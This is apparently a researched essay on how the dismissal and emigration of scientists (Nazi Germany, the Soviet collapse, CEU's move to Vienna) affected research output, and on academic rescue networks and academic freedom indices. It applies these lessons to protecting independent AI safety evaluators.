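Economists estimate the damage from the dismissals by comparing how much results changed in departments that lost professors with how much they changed in the others. Suppose the share of successful students falls from 40% to 25% in the first group and from 30% to 28% in the second. The first group started higher, but the method compares only the changes. Its share fell by 15 percentage points and the second group's by 2, so the estimated damage is 13 points.

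This method works only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the dismissals. Waldinger found that their paths were similar before 1933. Other Nazi policies, such as the limits on Jewish students, applied to all universities, so they should not distort the comparison much.

### Students suffered, but established professors did not

*Quality Matters* covers all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited the papers its professors had published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932. The 41 dismissed professors made up 18% of all mathematics professors, but their papers received 47% of these citations. Universities were slow to replace them, partly because the German states did not want to pay both a new professor's salary and the dismissed professor's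 pension.

The table shows how much a student gained from a department one standard deviation higher in quality. A standard deviation measures how widely values are spread around their average.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
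| Had work that anyone cited | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11 | 6.3 |

These effects are large, and the later ones lasted for whole careers. They don't show exactly how a good professor helps. A leading mathematician may teach students to choose better problems and may also write the letter that gets them a job, and students who lose the professor lose both.

Established scientists were much less affected. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts in Germany. Their output did not fall when their departments lost colleagues, even very distinguished ones. Waldinger's 2008 draft of the paper reports no effect even among people in the same department and speciality, such as theoretical physicists.

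The draft does report losses among co-authors. Losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years. There were too few joint papers in mathematics to test this. The published article's abstract covers only colleagues at the same university, so the co-author figures deserve less weight, but a separate study supports them. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) found that after 112 eminent academics died early and unexpectedly, their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by a lasting 5% to 8%.

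In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger suggests that the difference between students and professors arose because professors already belonged to networks outside their own university and most doctoral students did not.

Independent AI safety research may be vulnerable to the same kind of loss. A doctoral student whose supervisor leaves may never become an evaluator, whereas an experienced evaluator who loses a colleague can probably carry on, especially with collaborators elsewhere. The same can happen when a supervisor joins an AI company, because they may have little time for former students and be unable to discuss the company's models with them. A rescue plan that moves only well-known researchers could therefore leave behind the students, who would suffer most.

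### Losing people and losing buildings

During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed German university buildings. Because the bombing was also uneven, Waldinger (2016) could compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities in *Bombs, brains, and science*. Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. Losing 10% of its buildings cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much.

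The difference between the effects of the dismissals and the bombing grew with time. A 2013 draft of the study finds that damage from the dismissals persisted until 1980, almost half a century later, but that bombed departments had recovered by 1961. The published article reports the same short-run estimates and also concludes that only the loss of people did lasting harm.

Most of the dismissed scientists would have retired long before 1980, so their own missing papers can't explain the whole effect. Waldinger found that the departments also hired weaker scientists afterwards. Successful scientists want to work with other successful scientists, so a department that lost its stars became less attractive to good candidates, and the weaker scientists it hired made it less attractive still. This is why dismissing stars did much more damage than dismissing other scientists.

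This is compatible with the finding that the remaining professors worked as well as before. A department's total output can fall for decades even if everyone who remains is just as productive, because it replaced the people it lost with weaker ones. Similarly, an AI evaluator that lost its two or three best-known people could still have trouble recruiting after it had filled the gap in its testing.

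But Waldinger's comparison does not show that people always matter four times as much as equipment. Losing 10% of a department's buildings is a different kind of loss from losing 10% of its scientists, and the two cost different amounts. Germany also rebuilt its universities after the war, whereas most of the émigrés had settled elsewhere. The loss of buildings may have done little lasting harm because governments knew how to replace them and found the money.

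Modern science also uses far more expensive and specialised equipment. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment or materials had a substantial and lasting fall in output. That fall is much closer to what Waldinger found for the loss of people than for the loss of buildings.

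An AI safety group can replace some lost resources more easily than others. Chips are expensive, but rented chips are largely interchangeable, so a group with money can usually replace them. Test environments that a team has built over several years are harder to replace. If a group loses access to a closed model, only the developer can restore it, however skilled the team is. Waldinger's results are therefore a good argument for keeping teams together, but they don't justify neglecting access.

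War often destroys scientists' careers and equipment at the same time. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion. The war had damaged 22% of the top universities, and about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. These figures give a rough idea of the recent damage but can't separate the effect of lost careers from the effect of lost equipment.

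### What émigré chemists did for American invention

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, studied the effect of emigration on the receiving country. They chose chemistry because chemists patent many of their discoveries, which makes the results easier to count, and because much of the émigrés' most important work in physics was secret. They compared American inventors' patents from 1920 to 1970 in the émigré chemists' research fields with those in the fields of other German chemists.

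American patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. But the émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow in the United States anyway. Moser and her colleagues therefore also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have chosen a field with an American career in mind, and this confirmed a substantial increase.

The growth came from new people whom the émigrés attracted to these fields, not from higher productivity among American inventors already working in them. This fits Waldinger's evidence from Germany, where the loss of leading scientists made it harder to attract good successors. In both countries, much of a scientist's value to others came from attracting people to the same place or subject.

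A country that takes in AI evaluators might therefore gain more from the people they train and attract than from the evaluators' own reports. To get this benefit, the host would have to let them teach, supervise students and hire. A visiting fellowship without students would give them little chance to do so. The benefit may also take years to appear, which is a serious drawback if AI companies release more capable models every few months.

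### Soviet mathematicians and competition for posts

The arrival of talented foreigners can also hurt people who already work in a field. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). The Soviet government had isolated its mathematicians from the West for decades, and Soviet and Western mathematicians had specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 in statistics. American specialists in integral equations therefore faced far more new competitors than American statisticians did.

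Borjas and Doran used this difference to measure the effect in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. The Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work published less after the émigrés arrived and were less likely to write an exceptionally successful paper. Those with weaker records became more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but students of American advisers in the affected subjects lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

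The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the Americans' lost output, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much. They don't deny that the newcomers brought valuable ideas, and in 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis called the first Soviet visits "fantastic". But universities had limited posts, journals had limited space, and readers had limited attention.

The two economists set out the trade-off in a later paper, Borjas and Doran's *Which Peers Matter*. In the simplest version of their model, the percentage change in each mathematician's productivity after newcomers arrive is:

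- (φ − s) × m, if posts and other resources stay the same
- φ × m, if resources grow as fast as the number of mathematicians

Here *m* is the percentage increase in the number of mathematicians, φ is the percentage increase in knowledge from a 1% increase in the stock of ideas, and *s* is the share of output that depends on resources such as posts and computers. Suppose that *m* is 10%, φ is 0.1 and *s* is 0.3. Each mathematician's productivity falls by 2% if resources stay the same, but rises by 1% if resources also grow by 10%. These invented numbers illustrate why the same group of émigrés could help one field and hurt another.

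*Which Peers Matter* also examines what happened to mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union. Of the 12,224 who were active before the collapse, 1,051 emigrated. For every 10 percentage points of a subject's mathematicians who left, those who remained published about 7% more papers a year, presumably because they had fewer competitors. Losing colleagues in the same department had no consistent effect. But among the 5% of mathematicians with the best collaborators, output fell by 8% for every 10% of their collaborators who emigrated.

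These results help explain why Waldinger found no change among German professors. When a good colleague leaves, a scientist may lose useful advice but also a rival for money and promotion, and the two effects can cancel out, but losing a close and very able collaborator does more harm.

The American results for chemistry and mathematics may differ partly because of resources. Growing chemical companies could employ more inventors, while universities could less easily add posts in mathematics. The two studies also measured different outputs, patents in chemistry and papers in mathematics, and a patent is closer to a commercial product. Nobody has compared the two groups of émigrés using the same measure.

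Crowding out is probably a smaller danger for AI safety than it was for American mathematics in the 1990s, because donations are growing quickly and evaluators struggle to hire enough good people. The main shortage is likely to be access to developers. If a developer will work closely with only one or two outside teams, a newly arrived team might replace an existing one. A host government could reduce this risk by asking developers to admit more teams, or by bringing in people whose skills its own evaluators lack.

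### Former colleagues who had already left

In *Persecution and Escape*, Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2024) studied how professional contacts helped academics leave Nazi Germany. They compiled a list of 1,370 dismissed academics of Jewish origin and traced almost all of them. By January 1939, 74% had emigrated, compared with 31% of Germany's Jewish population as a whole. By January 1945, the figures were 81% and 51%. The Nazis murdered 6% of the academics, directly or indirectly.

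The United States took in the most, followed by the United Kingdom. At some point between 1934 and 1945, 57 of the academics worked at Cambridge, more than at any other foreign university. Istanbul was second with 51, ahead of Oxford.

For each academic, Becker et al. counted the Jewish colleagues who had worked in the same subject and city between 1929 and 1933 and had emigrated by the start of 1935. The average was about 11. An academic with ten more of these colleagues was 5 percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1939, and the difference lasted until 1945.

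People with many contacts may have had other advantages, such as a better reputation. The researchers accounted for reputation, age, languages and family. They also used the exemptions in the 1933 law, which let some scholars stay at first while their colleagues lost their jobs and often emigrated sooner. Academics could not control when their colleagues lost their jobs, so using this timing gave a fairer test, which produced almost the same estimate.

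Richard Courant left Göttingen in 1933, spent a year at Cambridge, and then went to New York University. Dozens of former colleagues wrote to him for help. He found a temporary post at Cambridge for the mathematician Fritz John, later helped him get a permanent one in Kentucky, and finally brought him to New York.

Courant knew things about John that a university could not learn from a publication list. Such private knowledge seems to have mattered generally. Contacts helped more in the humanities and social sciences, where outsiders find it harder to judge quality, than in the natural sciences and medicine. They also helped more in fields where people publish a few long works instead of many short ones.

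Recent contacts had about twice the effect of older ones. Having colleagues in Britain or the United States made an academic more likely to go to one of those two countries and less likely to go anywhere else. Family contacts helped somewhat less than professional ones, and other Jewish émigrés from the same city made no measurable difference.

These results support building contacts abroad before a crisis, though each contact adds only about half a percentage point if the effect is spread evenly across contacts. The contacts in the study had shared a subject and a city, and often a department, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit from someone met once at a conference. Joint tests and exchange visits are closer to what Becker and colleagues measured. Groups would need to repeat them every few years, because the value of a contact fades.

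Such contacts may be especially useful to AI evaluators, since much of their best work is confidential. A foreign university can't read a report that a developer has redacted, but someone who worked with the author can tell the university how good the author is. The steering effect is a reason to have contacts in more than one country. If most evaluators knew people only in London, they would probably move there and all depend on the same government.

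### Counting papers is not counting criticism

Papers, citations and patents measure scientific output reasonably well, but they don't measure whether researchers can criticise powerful people. Waldinger chose physics, chemistry and mathematics partly because Nazi ideology affected them much less than economics, psychology, history or sociology. Mathematicians could usually keep proving theorems without offending the government. The steady output of the professors who stayed is therefore weak evidence of what happens in a subject whose findings a government or company wants to suppress.

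AI evaluation is closer to those other subjects. An evaluator under pressure could publish as many papers as before but write about general methods instead of a named company's failures. Citations might even rise, because a general method is useful to more people. A study like Waldinger's would show no loss, although the public would have lost the work it most needed from an independent evaluator.

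A better measure would compare the same evaluators before and after they came under pressure. Researchers could record how many reports named a developer and disputed its safety claims, how soon after a model's release the reports appeared, and how much the developer redacted. They would also need a comparison group of evaluators that had not come under pressure, which would be very small because so few evaluators exist. Waldinger studied 33 mathematics departments and 690 doctoral students, but a study of AI evaluators might include only a dozen organisations, so one closure or one unusually critical report could change the result.

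## Programme records of modern academic freedom networks

Several organisations now continue the rescue work that began in 1933. Scholars at Risk, a non-profit network based at New York University, finds temporary posts for academics in danger. The Institute of International Education (IIE), whose head helped found the Emergency Committee in 1933, runs the Scholar Rescue Fund. Cara places academics mainly in Britain. Germany has the Philipp Schwartz Initiative, named after the pathologist who negotiated the Istanbul posts, and France has PAUSE, a national programme. Their records show how much this help costs, how long it takes and whom the rules exclude.

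### From application to post

According to Scholars at Risk's *SAR support application*, applicants start with a short questionnaire about their eligibility. Those who pass then fill in an online form, which takes about 20 minutes. For security reasons, they can't save the form and finish it later. Those who fail the questionnaire get a list of other places to try.

Staff then check the applicant's scholarship and the danger they face, according to the Illinois Scholars at Risk Program, which hosts endangered academics at the University of Illinois. Each applicant writes an account of the threat, usually one to three pages. Staff look for evidence such as dismissal letters, police reports, court papers and press articles, and compare the account with earlier cases from the same country. If there is little evidence, they may ask a regional expert or a lawyer who knows the case. They turn the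 case down if they can't verify the danger. Referees must send their letters straight to the network. Someone with few publications can submit a research proposal instead, which staff check for obvious plagiarism.

The Scholar Rescue Fund asks for two references about the applicant's work and two about the threat. If the US government pays for the fellowship, the State Department also vets the fellow.

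The next step is to find a host. Scholars at Risk's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists 665 members in 49 countries, more than 580 applicants a year and at least 164 positions arranged. That is about 28 positions for every 100 applicants, but it isn't a true acceptance rate, because some positions may have gone to people who applied in earlier years. A later summary, EURAXESS Bulgaria's *SAR Newsletter*, also gives 164 positions, in a year when the network helped more than 500 scholars in some way.

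German universities apply on behalf of scholars to the Humboldt Foundation's *Philipp Schwartz Initiative for researchers at risk*. The foundation expected to award up to 37 fellowships in the 2026 round. Universities that wanted Scholars at Risk or Cara to assess a threat had to ask by 19 January, and both organisations could take only a limited number of requests. Applications closed on 13 February, results were due at the end of May, and funding could start on 1 July. A successful case therefore took more than five months from the deadline for the threat assessment to the first possible payment.

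### Who pays

Scholars at Risk pays little of the cost of hosting scholars. Hosts and partners contributed almost $7 million for the 164 positions, or about $42,600 per position. The network spent another $2.3 million on its protection work, or about $14,300 per position.

The Scholar Rescue Fund gives fellows $30,000 for a year, and most can apply for a second and final year, according to IIE's *For Scholars*. The fund usually expects hosts to contribute too. The University of Hamburg's *The Institute of International Education's Scholar Rescue Fund*, which seems to describe an earlier and smaller grant of up to $25,000, says the host must at least match it. The fund has awarded more than 2,000 fellowships since 2002. In summer 2026 its committee chose 13 new fellows from six countries, IIE reports. The committee makes awards every quarter, so at that rate the fund would take on about 50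 people a year.

The Philipp Schwartz Initiative pays for a full fellowship of up to 24 months and gives the host university €20,000 for each fellow. The university can then apply for up to 12 more months if it shares the cost. PAUSE, which the Collège de France has run since 2017, pays part of the cost of a temporary post, and the host must fund the rest.

Cost-sharing makes the number of places depend on university finances, as the Rockefeller Foundation's half-salaries did in the 1930s. Universities may have to cut spending just when more scholars need help.

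### After the grant

Most of these programmes offer only temporary help. Cara's placements are usually visiting fellowships of one to two years or doctoral places. Cara tells applicants in *Get Support* that these are not jobs and that it does not help people find work afterwards. Fellows at Harvard Scholars at Risk must go home or find another placement when their fellowships end, though the programme's staff help them look.

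The rules also limit how long someone can move between programmes. IIE-SRF's *Eligibility criteria* normally exclude people who have lived outside their home country for more than two years or have already completed two years on a similar fellowship. The German limit is five years abroad. A scholar who spent two years in Britain with Cara's help could therefore go on to Germany for up to three more, but would usually be ineligible for IIE-SRF.

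The programmes' main published totals count grants and placements, so they don't show how many fellows later found lasting posts, returned home or left research. Individual stories show what is possible, but not how common it is. Maha Aldawi, a linguist who fled the war in Sudan, lost much of her research material but wrote two papers after Scholars at Risk found her a post at the University of California, San Diego. Fourteen former fellows spoke at an IIE workshop in 2026, but organisers tend to invite people whose careers went well, and those who left research are less likely to answer an alumni survey.

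Scholars at Risk surveyed more than 300 scholars and practitioners in 2025 about their experience of the network. The survey can reveal bad service, but it can't show what would have happened to respondents without help. High employment among former fellows would prove as little about the effect of help as the fame of scholars rescued in the 1930s, because the German selection committee chooses fellows partly by whether a promising new start in a research-related career seems likely.

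A fairer comparison is possible because the Scholar Rescue Fund can't support everyone who qualifies. Researchers could compare how the careers of narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants develop over five years. Some of the rejected applicants would get help elsewhere, which would make the fund's effect look smaller than it was. The groups would also be small, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

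### Counting attacks on universities

Scholars at Risk also keeps a public record of attacks on scholars, students and universities. Its researchers check each incident against several sources and sort it by type, such as violence, imprisonment, travel restrictions or loss of a post, according to The Trebuchet's *Scholars at Risk Releases Free to Think 2025* (2025).

Scholars at Risk's *Free to Think 2026* (2026) analyses 382 attacks. Luckhurst's *"Direct Repression" of Academics on the Rise, Report Finds* (2026) places them in 59 countries and territories between July 2025 and June 2026. For the previous year, Scholars at Risk's *Attacks on Higher Education Linked to Democratic Decline, Including in the US* (2025) reported 395 attacks in 49 countries.

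It is hard to read a trend from these totals. *Academic freedom under threat around the world*, from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), gives 328 verified incidents for the year in which Scholars at Risk counted 395 attacks. The totals probably differ because one incident can involve several kinds of attack. Scholars at Risk's annual report for 2024 also gives two totals for the year it covers, 379 on one page and 397 on another.

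The totals also don't measure severity. The 2025 edition covers a crackdown on student protests in Bangladesh in which up to 1,400 people died. The 2026 edition includes the University of Arkansas, which withdrew its offer to make Emily Suski dean of its law school after elected officials objected to a court brief she had signed in support of transgender athletes. Both belong in a record of pressure on universities, but adding them together is not very informative.

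The American figures show the same problem. BUILA's *Academic freedom "shrinking" in US and India, new report warns* reports around 40 attacks in the United States in the first half of 2025. Spitalniak (2026), in *US higher ed faces mounting attacks on academic freedom, report warns*, reports at least 40 in the following 12 months. If the two counts are comparable, new attacks became about half as frequent, although the later headline describes them as mounting. Pressure may still have grown, because an order counted as one attack in spring 2025 could still be in force a year later, and a single federal policy can affect thousands of researchers.

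Scholars at Risk warns that a low count of cases may mean that repression has worked, that people are censoring themselves, or that information is scarce. Its record is therefore more useful as an archive of checked cases than as a measure of how free a country is.

### How ratings become a score

The Academic Freedom Index measures whole countries instead of incidents. Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany produce it with V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy. The Academic Freedom Index (2026) covers 179 countries and territories and uses ratings from 2,357 experts. They judge five things:

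- freedom to research and teach
- freedom to exchange and publish academic work
- the autonomy of universities
- campus integrity, meaning the absence of surveillance and security forces on campus
- freedom of academic and cultural expression

Experts grade each of these on a scale from 0 to 4. A simple average of their grades could mislead, because some experts are stricter than others. V-Dem's statistical model therefore assumes that each country has a true level of freedom, *z*, which nobody can observe directly, and estimates it together with each expert's strictness and reliability. The probability that an expert gives a country grade *k* or lower is:

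Φ(τₖ − β × *z*)

Here τₖ is the point at which the expert switches from grade *k* to the next grade up, β is the expert's reliability, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. Suppose two experts, each with a reliability of 1, grade the same country, for which *z* is 0.5. The lenient expert switches from grade 2 to grade 3 at 0, and the strict expert switches at 1. The lenient expert then has a 31% chance of giving the country a grade of 2 or lower, and the strict expert has a 69% chance.

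V-Dem asks experts to grade descriptions of imaginary countries. The model uses these grades, along with ratings from experts who cover several countries, to estimate how strict experts are. A further step combines the five estimates into one score between 0 and 1, with a range of uncertainty. The index's researchers warn that if two countries' ranges overlap, nobody can say definitively which is freer.

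### The American score and its critics

Between 2015 and 2025, academic freedom fell substantially in 50 countries and rose in nine. The index's researchers count a change only if it is at least 0.1 and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

University autonomy in the United States fell unusually fast, from 3.3 out of 4 in 2019 to 2.4 in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025, according to the Volkswagen Foundation, which helps fund the index that produces these scores. The index's researchers attribute the fall through 2024 mainly to state governments and the drop in 2025 mainly to federal pressure, such as making research money depend on compliance with government demands. Autonomy also fell in Hungary, India and Turkey, but more gradually.

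On the overall index, the United States now ranks 30% to 40% of the way up from the bottom. Heterodox Academy's *The U.S. Ranks #85 on the 2025 Academic Freedom Index* reported that it was near the middle a year earlier. The two positions aren't strictly comparable, because each edition adds new experts and existing ones can revise old ratings. The three autonomy scores are safer to compare because they come from the same edition.

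Expert ratings can also shift with the experts' mood. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, found that objective signs of democracy, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little global decline in recent years, while expert ratings showed more. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that they found little evidence of this in their data. The experts rating the United States are judging a government that has cut research funding, possibly including their own. That is a reason to check the score against documented events, but it doesn't mean the experts are wrong, and the cancelled grants are real.

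Other critics think the main threat to academic freedom comes from inside universities, where scholars with conservative or unorthodox views may keep quiet for fear of their colleagues. The index's researchers reply that university autonomy and freedom to research and teach are strongly correlated across countries (0.91). This is weaker evidence than it looks because the same experts may rate both, so a low opinion of a government can lower both ratings. The comparison also includes dictatorships, so it is little help in judging whether more autonomy would make scholars freer in a country where universities already have plenty.

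The index doesn't cover AI safety non-profits such as METR. It could pick up an AI company's interference with a university, though, because it counts businesses and private funders among the outsiders who can threaten autonomy.

### Pressure on the networks themselves

The networks can lose their own funding. In its 2024 financial year, Scholars at Risk spent $3.8 million and took in $2.8 million. The timing of grants may explain the gap, as it explained most of Redwood's fall in revenue. One of the network's larger donors that year was the National Endowment for Democracy, which depends on the US government. In early 2025, the endowment lost access to its federal money and suspended payments to many of its grantees. That February, the State Department also paused funding for exchange programmes, including Fulbright grants that IIE administers.

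European programmes are exposed to funding decisions by other governments. Germany's Foreign Office helps pay for the Philipp Schwartz Initiative, alongside private foundations. The European Union supplied €35 million for displaced Ukrainian researchers through a scheme that Scholars at Risk's European office helps run. It supported 124 people in its first round and about 50 more in its second, but no longer takes applications.

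Host universities have also come under pressure. In April 2025 the US government froze about $1 billion in funding for Cornell and $790 million for Northwestern. The next month it tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students and hosting exchange visitors, but a judge intervened. A university under this kind of pressure has less money for visiting scholars and may be unable to get them visas.

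Border restrictions are probably the most serious problem. Luckhurst reports that the United States now fully or partly bars nationals of 39 countries. These include Afghanistan, Iran, Sudan and Yemen, the home countries of 77 of the 149 scholars whose placements Scholars at Risk itemised in 2024. Many Scholars at Risk members are American universities, so the restrictions cut scholars who need help off from a large share of possible hosts. In August 2025 France suspended evacuations from Gaza over a Palestinian student's antisemitic posts, and the suspension also delayed people to whom PAUSE had already awarded places.

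Scholars who have arrived safely can still have trouble staying. According to Endangered Scholars Worldwide, in 2026 Texas barred its public universities from seeking new H-1B visas, the usual visa for foreign professors, for a year, and Florida did the same for eight months. A public university in either state might want to hire a visiting fellow permanently but be unable to.

The networks have responded partly by placing scholars closer to home. IIE's *Now In Its 24th Year, Scholar Rescue Fund Surpasses 2,000th Fellowship* reports that 30% of the fund's fellows took placements in their home regions in a recent year. Regional placements make the fund less dependent on American visas, although the host universities may have less money and equipment.

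### Would an AI evaluator qualify?

Suppose an American engineer has tested AI models at a non-profit for three years. She has a master's degree but no doctorate. Her employer closes after its main donor leaves, and nobody is threatening her.

| Programme | Her academic record | Her circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars at Risk | Probably acceptable, since it does not require a doctorate | She faces no violation of her rights |
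| Scholar Rescue Fund | Weak, since it prefers a doctorate and university experience | She faces no targeted threat |
| Cara | Her degree is enough, but work at a non-profit may not count as an academic post | She is not at risk |
| Philipp Schwartz Initiative | Not acceptable without a doctorate or equivalent | She is not at risk |

She would fail all four, and the programmes at Illinois and Harvard don't accept US citizens or permanent residents. These rules are reasonable because the networks already turn away eligible people who face prison or worse, and a place for her would mean one fewer for them.

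If a government singled out an AI safety researcher for her findings, her chances of getting help from the Scholar Rescue Fund would improve a little, because the fund considers threats to careers as well as to lives. But she would still have to show that she couldn't continue her work at home, and a lost contract or a hostile press statement would not prove that.

Some foreign evaluators fare worse under these rules. For example, an Iranian who has worked in California for six years might lose his visa after publishing a critical report. He could be in danger if he went home, but he would have lived abroad too long to qualify for the German programme and usually for the Scholar Rescue Fund. Scholars at Risk might still take his case. A researcher who got into trouble while living in Iran would have a better chance with all three.

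These programmes help computer scientists. The placements Scholars at Risk listed in 2024 included eight in computer science, five of them for Afghans. The network was later looking for a host for a computer scientist from Sudan. The list gives only each person's field and country, so it doesn't show whether any of them worked on AI.

### What AI safety could borrow

The case file is probably the most useful thing to copy. An office for AI evaluators could collect references, work samples and visa details before anyone was in trouble. It would ask what the evaluator had lost and what work they could continue, rather than ask for proof of danger. The office would need referees who had seen the evaluator's confidential reports, and it would need to keep the files secure because AI companies' recruiters would want a list of evaluators who might leave.

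A list of hosts would be just as helpful. Scholars at Risk publishes a list of people looking for places in Germany, but with so few evaluators, listing the hosts would make more sense. Each entry could give the host's computing power and earliest starting date, as well as the number of places agreed in advance. Existing programmes mostly consider people one at a time, but the office should also place whole teams where it can.

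Emergency grants would need to be faster than most academic fellowships. Academy in Exile, a German programme, offers three-month stipends as well as fellowships of 12 to 24 months, according to the New University in Exile Consortium's *Academy in Exile*. Paying six evaluators for three months, at $200,000 a year each, would cost $300,000. That might keep a team together while it looked for a new funder, but only if the money arrived within days.

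Donors could easily afford such an office for AI evaluators, which would need only a handful of staff. Scholars at Risk's total spending in 2024, excluding its separate European office, was about 2% of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. But if Coefficient funded the whole office, the office would be least secure if Coefficient withdrew, which is when evaluators would need it most.

Public monitoring would also work for AI safety research, with some changes. A register could record who withdrew money, access or permission to publish, when they did so, what reason they gave and whether they later restored it. Staff would have to separate pressure from ordinary events such as the end of a grant, and give the company or government a chance to reply. Many evaluators have signed non-disclosure agreements, and in such a small field readers could often guess who was behind an anonymous report.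 The register might therefore have to hold some cases back for a year or more. An index based on expert ratings would work less well, because most qualified experts would be rating pressure on themselves or their friends.

The threat assessments, evacuations and campaigns for imprisoned scholars would do little to help an evaluator who has only lost funding. The standard grant of $30,000 a year would be too small to retain most evaluators, and no rescue network can restore access to a model.

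## Case studies of institutions that moved or found hosts abroad

Rescue networks mostly place people one at a time. An institution that moves as a whole can keep its staff, records and name together, as the Warburg library did in 1933. Central European University (CEU) and the European Humanities University (EHU) had to leave the countries where they taught, and both still exist.

### Central European University, from Budapest to Vienna

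The financier George Soros founded Central European University (CEU) in 1991, and it had legal standing in both the United States and Hungary. According to the education newsletter WENR, New York State had chartered it, and both American and Hungarian bodies had accredited it. In 2018 it had about 1,200 master's and doctoral students and 770 staff.

On 4 April 2017, Hungary, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, hurriedly amended its higher education law. Universities from outside Europe could now award degrees in Hungary only if they also taught in their home country and that country had a treaty with Hungary. Central European University (CEU) had no campus in the United States, its home country. The law also affected other foreign universities, but CEU was most at risk, and the government was then campaigning against its founder, George Soros.

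CEU tried to comply by starting to teach in New York State with Bard College. Hungarian officials negotiated an agreement with the state, but their government declined to sign it. Hungary postponed the deadline by a year, to January 2019. In March 2018 CEU told staff and students it would open a satellite campus in Vienna, which could become its new home if Hungary refused permission, as Global Voices (2018) reported.

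That December CEU announced it would launch all its American degrees in Vienna from September 2019. In a statement carried by the Budapest Business Journal, it explained that the law would stop it from admitting new students after 1 January. Students already enrolled could finish in Budapest. CEU had nine months to open a campus, but it had begun preparing nine months before that.

Michael Ignatieff, CEU's rector, put the cost of the move at €200 million up to 2025, according to the AFP report *University targeted in Hungary opens in Vienna* (2019). That is about €260,000 per member of staff. Soros paid for the move. At the opening of the Vienna campus in November 2019, he promised CEU an additional €750 million, according to Times Higher Education, or €550 million, according to Research Professional News' *Funding boosted as Hungarian government forces university to move*. Either sum was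 more than twice the cost of the move, though Soros also meant the money to support a wider network of universities.

Some staff moved and many commuted the 240 kilometres between Budapest and Vienna. Students from outside Europe had a harder time. TRT World's *Students at Soros-funded university endure nightmare Vienna move* (2021) reports that CEU expected its Austrian accreditation by May 2020 but got it in July. Students never got the block of embassy appointments they had been expecting. They could stay in Austria for only 90 days without a permit, while the immigration office could take six months to issue one. A student representative estimated that fewer than half of the students had relocated by the end of 2020, and that 45 to 50 were stuck in the immigration process. The pandemic also made everything slower. CEU replied that it had provided guidance and individual help throughout.

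### The 2020 ruling

The European Commission took Hungary to court over the law and won. On 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-66/18 Commission v Hungary* that both conditions broke Hungary's commitments under world trade rules and violated the academic freedom guaranteed by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The treaty condition made a university's ability to operate depend on the political will of the Hungarian authorities. The second condition, that a university also teach in its home country, was no test of the quality of its teaching in Hungary.

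The ruling came three and a half years after the law and 22 months after CEU had announced its move. In Verfassungsblog's *Finally* (2020), Renáta Uitz explains how the delay helped the government. She was a law professor at CEU, but the dates support her account. Hungary's Constitutional Court had suspended CEU's own complaint in June 2018 to wait for the European ruling. The government never revoked CEU's licence, so the university had no decision to challenge directly, and it could not take part in the Commission's case. Meanwhile, officials could argue that CEU had chosen to leave.

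The university had to recruit students every year, so it could not wait for a judgment with no known date. An organization that evaluates AI models has even less time, because a test of a new model loses most of its value within months.

### What CEU kept and lost

CEU is now slightly larger than it was in 2018. Német (2026), in *A CEU nyitott a budapesti visszatérésre, de nem költözne vissza teljesen Bécsből*, reports 476 employees in Vienna and 312 in Budapest, most of them administrators, and more than 1,400 students. CEU lost its degree teaching in Hungary, but its research institutes stayed. In 2024 it began to close its Hungarian legal entity because the last students on Hungarian-accredited courses were about to graduate, according to Daily News Hungary's *CEU to close its door for good in Budapest*.

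Before CEU moved, Hungarians were its largest national group of students, at about 15%. Americans are now the largest group on its master's courses, at 10%. CEU still educates people from all over the world but has less contact with the society it was founded to serve.

CEU has also had trouble finding a permanent home in Vienna. The Austrian press-release service OTS (2022) reported that CEU had given up its plan to move into the Otto Wagner Areal, a historic complex whose design would have suffered from the conversion. Two years later, a campaigner against the departure from Budapest wrote that Soros's foundations would not pay for a new campus building (CEU Alumni Petitioner, 2024, *CEU to maintain its presence in Budapest*). That November, however, the Open Society Foundations committed to supporting CEU through 2032 and beyond. The move freed CEU from the Hungarian government's pressure,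 but the university still depends on this one donor.

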